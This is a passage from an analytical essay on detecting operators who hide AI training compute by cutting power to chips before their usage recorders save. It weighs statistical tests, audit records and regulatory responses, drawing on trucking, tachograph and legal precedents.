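The formula assumes that every chip has the same crash rate, but real clusters contain a few machines that fail repeatedly. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, distinguishes random failures, such as those caused by cosmic rays, from systematic ones caused by manufacturing defects, ageing or bad configuration.

Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail, 1.2% of one cluster and 1.7% of the other. On Delta, one GPU produced 99% of all errors of one memory type. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examined seven incidents at a computing centre in Göttingen in which GPUs suddenly became unreachable. All seven occurred on the same three servers.

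If 1.2% of the chips in the fleet of 100,000 are faulty and crash three times a year on average, about 35% of those faulty chips would have four or more crashes in a year. That would add 423 chips with only accidental crashes to the six in the table, so most chips that fail the simple test would be faulty.

An operator who blames a faulty chip could hand it over for a hardware test, which can help check the claim. More than 85% of Meta's lemon servers failed such a test, but some passed, so a pass wouldn't prove evasion.

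A Dutch court made the equal-rates mistake in the case of Lucia de Berk, a nurse sentenced to life in prison for murder after an unusual number of deaths and medical emergencies during her shifts. The court's statistical expert put the chance of so many incidents at 1 in 342 million, assuming that every nurse had the same chance of an incident and that shifts were independent. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, used the same data but let incident rates vary between nurses, and got 1 in 49. A later court reversed the conviction.

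A similar allowance changes the crash table even if no chip is clearly faulty. If crash rates across chips follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2, the chance of four or more crashes is (0.2/1.2)⁴, or about 1 in 1,300. The expected number of honest chips in the fleet with that many crashes is then 77 instead of six.

The evidence in the de Berk case was also circular. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classed incidents as suspicious because de Berk had been present. A verifier could repeat this error by looking harder for unexplained crashes on chips already under suspicion. Whoever classifies the crashes should therefore do so before learning which chip or operator they belong to.

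### Crashes that happen together

The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, but an outage can stop thousands of chips at once. If a site with 100,000 chips has two power failures in a year, any chip that crashes two other times reaches four crashes, and the table gives 1,752 such chips. The verifier should count a shared outage as one event for the site and leave it out of each chip's own total.

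The operator could exploit this rule by cutting power to the whole site. Site-wide outages therefore need a separate test, but there is very little data to base one on. Delta had one power event in 855 days, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.01 to 2.4 a year. At the top of that range, an honest site would have four or more power failures in a year about 22% of the time. A verifier would need outage records from many sites to narrow the range.

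Smaller groups of chips can also fail together. On Titan, an older American supercomputer, failures appeared to cluster by cabinet, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that Titan's GPUs failed sooner in the top cage of a cabinet than the bottom one, and that a first failure could trigger later ones. The fairest comparison for a chip is therefore with others of the same model, in similar positions, over the same months. But if one operator owns most of those chips, frequent deliberate power cuts would raise the baseline failure rate and make each cut look normal.

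### Operators who stay below the threshold

An operator who knows that four crashes on one chip in a year trigger an investigation can stop at three. The verifier can counter this by adding up crashes across the fleet. If ordinary failures crash each chip an average of 0.2 times a year, 100,000 chips should have about 20,000 crashes a year, with a standard deviation of about 141. Three crashes per chip would bring the total to 300,000.

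A verifier needs an accurate estimate of λ, the honest crash rate, to interpret the fleet total. If the true rate could be 10% higher than the estimate, the expected total could be off by 2,000, which is 14 times the random variation. An operator could hide up to 2,000 deliberate cuts within that uncertainty. Counting more chips doesn't help, because the error grows with the fleet.

### Combining the evidence with prior suspicion

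The Poisson test gives the chance of the crashes if the operator is honest. The verifier wants the reverse, the chance that the operator is honest given the crashes. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of evasion after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the operator is evading, divided by its chance if the operator is honest. If deliberate cuts raise a chip's crash rate from λ to μ, the ratio for *n* crashes in *t* years is

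(μ/λ)^*n* × *e*^(−(μ−λ)*t*).

Suppose λ = 0.2 and an evading operator cuts power four times a year on average, so μ = 4.2. Exactly four crashes in a year then give a ratio of about 3,560. If the honest chips include the 1.2% of lemons, the ratio falls to 94, because a lemon could easily have crashed four times.

| Chips used for evasion, before the evidence | Chance of evasion after four crashes, no lemons | With 1.2% lemons |
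|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The same four crashes can thus make evasion very likely or leave it very unlikely, depending on the starting odds, which nobody knows for AI chips. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in medical cases in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*. Investigators in an ordinary murder case usually know that somebody killed the victim, but in these medical cases it is uncertain whether any crime took place. Likewise, a crashed chip doesn't show that anybody wanted to hide work.

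*On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* reports that the econometrician De Vos argued for a Bayesian approach in the de Berk case, but it also says there is no single well-defined way to use statistics in such a case. A Bayesian approach is practical for a verifier because it makes the starting odds explicit, so the operator can dispute them. It also shows why stronger evidence than a crash count is worth having.

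### When in the recording interval the chip crashes

The timing of an ordinary failure should be unrelated to the recording schedule, so the failure should be equally likely at any point in the interval between updates. An operator gains most by cutting power just before an update. The chance that *n* ordinary failures all fall in the last tenth of their intervals is 0.1^*n*, or one in a million for six failures. This test doesn't depend on the failure rate λ, so it shouldn't flag a crash-prone chip more often than any other.

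The verifier can also pool crashes from the whole fleet. Of 20,000 honest crashes, about 2,000 should fall in the last tenth, with a standard deviation of about 42. If the operator adds 200 deliberate cuts there, the number rises to about 2,200, which is more than four standard deviations above the 2,020 expected from 20,200 honest crashes. The verifier could not detect these cuts from the total number of crashes alone, because they increase it by only 1%.

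The operator can avoid detection by cutting power at random points instead, but each cut then hides only half an interval on average. For the example chip, the hidden share of normal throughput would fall from 17% to 9%.

The difficulty is knowing when the chip failed. A capacitor that gave the recorder time to save the moment of failure would also let it save the exact count, so no work would be missing. If the recorder instead stored a small mark ten times per interval, those marks would limit the missing work to a tenth of an interval. Timing evidence is therefore most useful when it comes from outside the chip, such as from a power meter whose readings the verifier can compare with the time of the last durable update.

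Ordinary crashes may also be spread unevenly across the recording interval. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that saving checkpoints and synchronising large groups of GPUs cause sudden swings in power and temperature that stress the hardware. Larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically save checkpoints hourly. If the recorder also saves hourly and the two schedules stay aligned, crashes caused by these swings could concentrate at one point in the recording interval.

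Checkpoints provide a second timing test, because an operator who plans a power cut saves the training state just beforehand, while accidental crashes can happen at any point between checkpoints. If a chip always crashes minutes after a completed save, the crashes may be deliberate, though the electrical stress of saving might sometimes explain the pattern.

### Records that could confirm an accident

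Other records may show whether a crash had an ordinary cause. Their value depends on who controls them.

| Record | What it could show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records of neighbouring chips | Whether they stopped too | Their recorders, but the operator controls their power |
| Facility power logs | Whether and where the power failed | The operator |
| A sealed meter | The same, and how much power the chips were drawing | The verifier, if the operator can't bypass it |
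| Grid outage reports | Whether the site lost its supply | The grid company |
| Job and monitoring logs | What was running, and any errors | The operator |
| Repair reports | Whether the chip had a fault | The manufacturer, if it does the repair |

Records from neighbouring chips are probably the most useful evidence for telling a deliberate crash from an accident, because each chip signs its own. Chips in one server usually share power supplies, so a supply failure should leave gap entries on all of them. If only one chip records a power loss while the others keep working, the operator should be able to point to a fault in that chip or its connection. Matching gaps are weaker evidence of an accident, because the operator can also cause them by switching off the whole server.

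Even detailed job logs can miss hidden work. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a public dataset from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 GPUs, that pairs scheduler records with power readings taken every 100 milliseconds. The dataset has no power readings for GPUs that the scheduler hadn't assigned to a job, so an operator could run work outside the scheduler without leaving any trace in data like this.

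The TX-Gaia cluster also emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, apparently for maintenance. Planned maintenance leaves time for an orderly shutdown, so a gap entry on such a day is harder to excuse than one during a storm.

Honest operators often can't produce complete records. Bidollahkhani and colleagues matched 69 GPU incidents between January 2025 and February 2026, but had complete monitoring data ready for only 15. When a GPU became unreachable, some or all of its readings disappeared, usually with no warning in the temperature or power figures. The monitoring system collected readings every ten minutes, too infrequently to place a crash within a one-minute recording interval.

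Records from a single site can also disagree without dishonesty. On Meta's larger research cluster, 57% of the failures that made a GPU unreachable over its main data connection lacked the matching error code from the GPU. A missing or contradictory log should therefore count only slightly against an operator. Matching logs should count only slightly in the operator's favor if the operator controls them all, because someone who can forge one can probably forge the rest.

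### Limiting the total amount of missing work

The verifier can avoid judging motive by adding up the work that may be missing for each gap entry, over a chip's life and across the operator's fleet, and setting a limit on the total.

Suppose an operator deliberately cuts power three times a year to a chip that saves its count every hour. A rule that flags four crashes in a year would catch this only in years when the chip also crashes by accident, which is about 18% of years if accidental crashes average 0.2 a year. A limit of five hours of possibly missing work over five years would catch it by the sixth cut at the latest, in the second year. At the same accidental crash rate, about 59 in 100,000 honest chips would also exceed that limit within the five years.

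A fleet-wide limit can catch evasion spread even more thinly across chips. Suppose 100,000 of the example chips save their counts once a day, and the operator cuts the power to each chip once a year, just before a save. This hides 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 86% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Only about 115 chips would reach four crashes in the year. The fleet's average would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 crashes per chip a year, which looks suspicious only if the verifier can rule out an honest rate that high. For comparison, Meta's larger research cluster had 2.4 failures per server a year.

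Suppose the verifier allows at most 10²⁴ operations of possibly missing work a year, a tenth of the threshold. Each crash uses up 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations of this allowance, so the fleet reaches the limit after about 11,600 crashes, whatever their cause. The verifier can apply the limit without knowing λ.

The designer does need λ, because honest crashes use up the allowance too. At 0.2 a year, an honest fleet would have 20,000 crashes and exceed the limit in about seven months. For *N* chips with top speed *r* and an annual limit *L*, the recording interval has to satisfy

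*T* ≤ *L* / (*N*λ*r*).

In this example, *T* can be at most 14 hours. If honest chips might crash as often as twice a year, *T* can be at most 1.4 hours. With one-minute updates and 0.2 crashes per chip a year, the honest fleet would use 0.12% of its allowance. A dishonest operator would have to crash every chip about 167 times in a year to use all of it.

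## What consequence an unexplained crash should have

A limit on missing work determines when a verifier should act, but a regulator still has to decide what should happen to the operator. Regulators of trucks and taxis already deal with recorders that lose power, often in vehicles whose drivers would benefit from a gap in the record.

### Trucks and taxis

US law limits how long truck drivers may drive, and many trucks carry an electronic logging device (ELD) to record their hours. Federal regulations (eCFR) require an ELD to be working within a minute of the engine receiving power and to stay on for as long as the engine does. The ELD usually reads the odometer and total engine hours from the engine's control unit, so after a gap it can compare these readings with its last entry and detect driving it missed.

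The ELD logs each suspected gap as a "power data diagnostic event". If the missing driving time across all drivers adds up to 30 minutes or more in 24 hours, the ELD must also report a power compliance malfunction. Event numbers continue across power cycles, and drivers can't edit the entries for engine power or malfunctions.

After a malfunction, the driver must notify the trucking company in writing within 24 hours. The driver must also reconstruct on paper any missing records for that day and the previous seven days, and keep a paper log until the device works again. FMCSA, the federal agency in charge of the rules, gives the company eight days to repair or replace the device. A company that needs longer must apply for an extension and explain what it has done so far. Companies must also explain any driving time that no driver has claimed, or assign it to the right driver. The rules include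 no presumption that anyone cheated, and the truck can stay on the road in the meantime.

The rules may soon change. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the government planned to propose revisions in May 2026, while FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers' ELDs* mentions a proposal in November 2026.

The 30-minute threshold would be far too generous for AI chips if a regulator applied it to each chip separately. Limits on driving hours apply to individual drivers, so the verifier doesn't need to add up missing time from different trucks, but computation adds up across chips. If someone hid 29 minutes of work a day on each of ten thousand of the example chips, the hidden work would total 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 64% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

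European trucks carry tachographs. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) distinguishes an "event", which may result from attempted fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a malfunction. A power interruption counts as an event. According to the Government of Gibraltar's copy of the technical rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC*, the tachograph must record interruptions of more than 200 milliseconds. The rule exempts the voltage dip when the engine starts and any power cuts during calibration or an official check.

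For each interruption it keeps, the tachograph stores the start and end times, the cards inserted, and the number of similar events that day. It may wait until the power returns to write this, as a chip would with a gap entry. It keeps the longest interruption for each of the last ten days that had one, plus the five longest of the past year. A driver could remove an old interruption from the record by causing brief power cuts on ten later days, unless the old one was among the five longest. A chip with little memory should instead keep a running total of the work that may be missing, because later crashes can't remove what earlier ones added.

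If a tachograph breaks down, the driver must keep a signed written record and the company must have an approved workshop repair the device. The authorities can ban the vehicle from the road if the company does not get it repaired. Officers with enough evidence to reasonably suspect fraud can send the vehicle for tests, and can seize the equipment as evidence if the tests reveal a manipulation device. A recorded power cut therefore seems to give officers a reason to look more closely, but is not proof of an offence.

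A taximeter responds to power loss by a fixed rule, without anyone's judgement. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires it to keep its data through a brief voltage drop, such as when the driver restarts the engine. After a longer drop, it must abandon the measurement in progress and return to "For Hire". The driver presumably loses the metered fare and so has little reason to cut the power. To treat short and long cuts differently, a chip would need a trustworthy way to measure how long the power was off.

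### When a court may assume the worst

Civil courts face a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit loses records that might have helped the other. The court can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the lost records were unfavorable to the side that lost them. US federal courts used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough to justify this. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) reports that four federal appeals courts had concluded that it could be enough, and a fifth had done so in at least one circumstance.

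A December 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set a uniform standard for the permanent loss of electronic information that a party should have preserved for litigation (Allman, 2024, *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*). The court may impose the most severe sanctions, including an adverse inference, only if that party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation" (Lender, Hochstadt and Kirsztajn, 2019). For lesser failings, the court can order milder measures to repair the harm.

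The committee behind the rule reasoned that even gross negligence doesn't logically support the inference that the lost evidence was unfavorable. A careless company can just as easily lose records that would have helped it.

Judges still have to decide what proves intent. In the O'Berry case, a lawsuit over a road accident, the company ADM had lost a driver's log and other electronic data. Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* reports that the decision depended on whether ADM had acted with intent, which the court inferred from the company's irresponsible behaviour. That inference is hard to reconcile with the committee's reasoning. A court might draw the same inference about an operator who neglects a data centre's power supply.

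Rule 37(e) applies only to lawsuits, and a chip regulator could adopt a different standard. But the committee's argument also applies to power cuts. Accidental crashes interrupt permitted work as well as forbidden work, so a missing entry by itself is weak evidence of what the chip was doing. The rule leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged, so an operator who loses the chip itself might face a stricter standard in some courts.

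### Four possible responses

A regulator could count the most work the chip might have done toward the operator's total, and infer nothing about the cause of the crash. A recorder that uses reservations has already counted this work before the crash. Nobody has to prove a motive, every operator faces the same rule, and the verifier can't make a false accusation. An operator can't lower the recorded total by cutting the power. However, frequent crashes may be attempts to damage the recorder, for example by interrupting its memory writes, and a verifier who infers nothing from them would miss that warning.

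Another option is to inspect chips that crash too often or have too much work missing. A crash count can't prove evasion, but a mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. Inspectors can also find evidence that wouldn't appear in any log, such as a switch beside the chip or a broken seal. They don't need to check every flagged chip. If an operator has used 30 of the flagged chips for evasion, inspectors who check a random tenth of all flagged chips have a 96% chance of checking at least one of the 30. But they may find nothing if the operator has had time to remove the switch.

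A regulator could also presume evasion unless the operator explains the crash. The operator controls most of the evidence, including job logs, power logs and access to the building. The presumption would give operators a strong reason to keep good records and replace faulty chips, and they could not gain by staying silent. The verifier could reach a decision without visiting the site.

But honest operators often lack the evidence. If complete records were as rare as Bidollahkhani and colleagues found, a fleet with 20,000 accidental crashes a year would lack complete records for about 15,700 of them. A dishonest operator can prepare a convincing set of logs before cutting the power, so the presumption may punish poor record-keeping more reliably than evasion.

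The strictest response is to keep the chip disabled until the verifier clears it. The best argument for this is that a later penalty can't undo work that has already produced a dangerous model. PALÆMON and Petrie's off-switch work in much the same way. The wait also makes repeated power cuts much less useful for hiding work. If clearance takes a day, an operator who cuts the power just before each hourly save can hide work at only 4% of the chip's normal speed, compared with 92% if the chip restarts in five minutes.

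Honest operators might find the delay tolerable. If each chip in a cluster of 16,000 averages 0.2 accidental crashes a year, about nine chips would be waiting for clearance at any time, and the operator could keep spares. But a site-wide power failure would disable all 16,000 at once, so the verifier would need a way to clear them as a group.

A regulator could also start with milder responses and move to harsher ones. The EU's tachograph rules, for example, first require a written record and a repair, and impose a ban only if the company doesn't carry out the repair.

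### Four difficult cases

Suppose an honest operator's site loses power twice a week, or 104 times a year. The table shows the effect on each chip, assuming the chip is always busy and clearance takes a day.

| Response | Effect over a year |
|---|---|
| Charge, with 60-second reservations | Record up to 0.02% of a year's work too high |
| Charge, with 26-minute reservations | Record up to 0.5% too high |
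| Charge, with day-long licences | Record up to 28% too high |
| Inspect | Inspectors visit, and may confirm that the supply is poor |
| Presume evasion | Operator must explain 104 power failures |
| Stop until cleared | Chip idle for 28% of the year |

Reports from the grid company could support the operator's explanations, but an operator with its own generator would have none. The stop would put heavy pressure on the operator to buy backup batteries. That may be reasonable for a large data centre, but would be a much greater burden on a small laboratory in a region with an unreliable grid.

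The regulator should deduct operations from a fixed allowance for each unexplained crash, because a wealthy evader could treat fines or the price of extra allowances as an ordinary business cost. Even with a fixed allowance, an evader with operations to spare could use crashes to obscure when the chip worked and for whom. Inspections might uncover this, but presuming evasion may achieve little against someone who can afford to forge good evidence. Stopping the chip after a crash would delay the evader, who could make up some of the lost time by buying more chips. If stops slowed hidden work to 4% of normal speed, 25 chips could do as much of it as one chip running normally.

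A third party, such as a competitor, a disgruntled employee or a hostile state, might instead cut the power to use up the victim's allowance. Using up an amount equal to 1% of a chip's full year of work would take more than 5,000 cuts with 60-second reservations, but only four with day-long licences.

Stopping the chips would make sabotage much more effective, because a power cut of a few seconds could shut down a whole site for a day. Presuming evasion would be even more unfair, since the victim may not know why the chips crashed. Rule 37(e) partly protects against this kind of unfairness, because it applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information. A chip regulator could likewise excuse operators who had taken reasonable steps to secure their power supply. Inspectors might discover the sabotage, but a competitor might also cause crashes to subject a rival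 to disruptive inspections.

The hardest case is a state that has joined a treaty and provides signed readings from its chips, but refuses to admit inspectors. The verifier can still count missing work against the state. But a threshold for inspections has no effect unless the treaty also sets a consequence for refusing them. The treaty could presume evasion, but refusal is only weak evidence of it, because the state might be protecting military secrets.

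A stop would also work without inspectors. But the state would have to let an outside body decide when its chips could run again after every power failure, and might reject the treaty for that reason. The state might also be able to break into the chip's enclosure and disable the stop.

If the state also withholds the readings, counting the maximum possible work against its limit starts to resemble an accusation. Ten thousand of the example chips could do 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year without readings, more than 30 times the EU's threshold. The verifier would then have to treat the state as having broken the limit, or accept that it can't tell whether the state did.

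### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement comes down to the cost of a false accusation. Let *p* be the chance that the operator was evading, *B* the benefit of acting against an evader, and *F* the harm of acting against an honest operator. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*).

If a wrongful penalty does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the verifier needs to be at least 90% sure of evasion before imposing one. If inspecting an evader does nine times as much good as inspecting an honest operator does harm, 10% is enough to justify an inspection. Suppose a chip crashes four times in a year, in a fleet where 1.2% of the honest chips are faulty. If operators use 1 in 100 chips for evasion, the chance that this chip is one of them is 49%, which justifies an inspection but not a penalty. If they use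 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.9%, and an inspection is worthwhile only if its benefit is at least about 110 times its harm. People who disagree about whether to presume evasion may therefore disagree mainly about how common it is.

The value of the hidden work also matters, unless the recorder uses reservations. If 100,000 of the example chips save their counts every hour after doing the work, one coordinated power cut can hide 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and 28 cuts can hide more than the EU's threshold. The verifier could add the missing operations afterwards, but the work would already be done. That makes a stop easier to defend, although saving every second would reduce what each cut can hide to 10²⁰ operations.

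Outside evidence can make a harsh response fairer. Truck regulators can often measure how much driving is missing from a log because the odometer doesn't depend on the electronic logging device, and newer tachographs compare motion sensor readings with satellite positions. The nearest equivalent for an AI chip would be a sealed power meter. If it showed that the chip had been idle just before a crash, the verifier could refund the charge. If it showed the chip running at full power, the verifier would know that work was probably missing from the record, but not why the chip had crashed.

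Without outside evidence of what caused a crash, an explanation rests only on the operator's word, and the fairest response is probably to count the maximum possible work against the operator.
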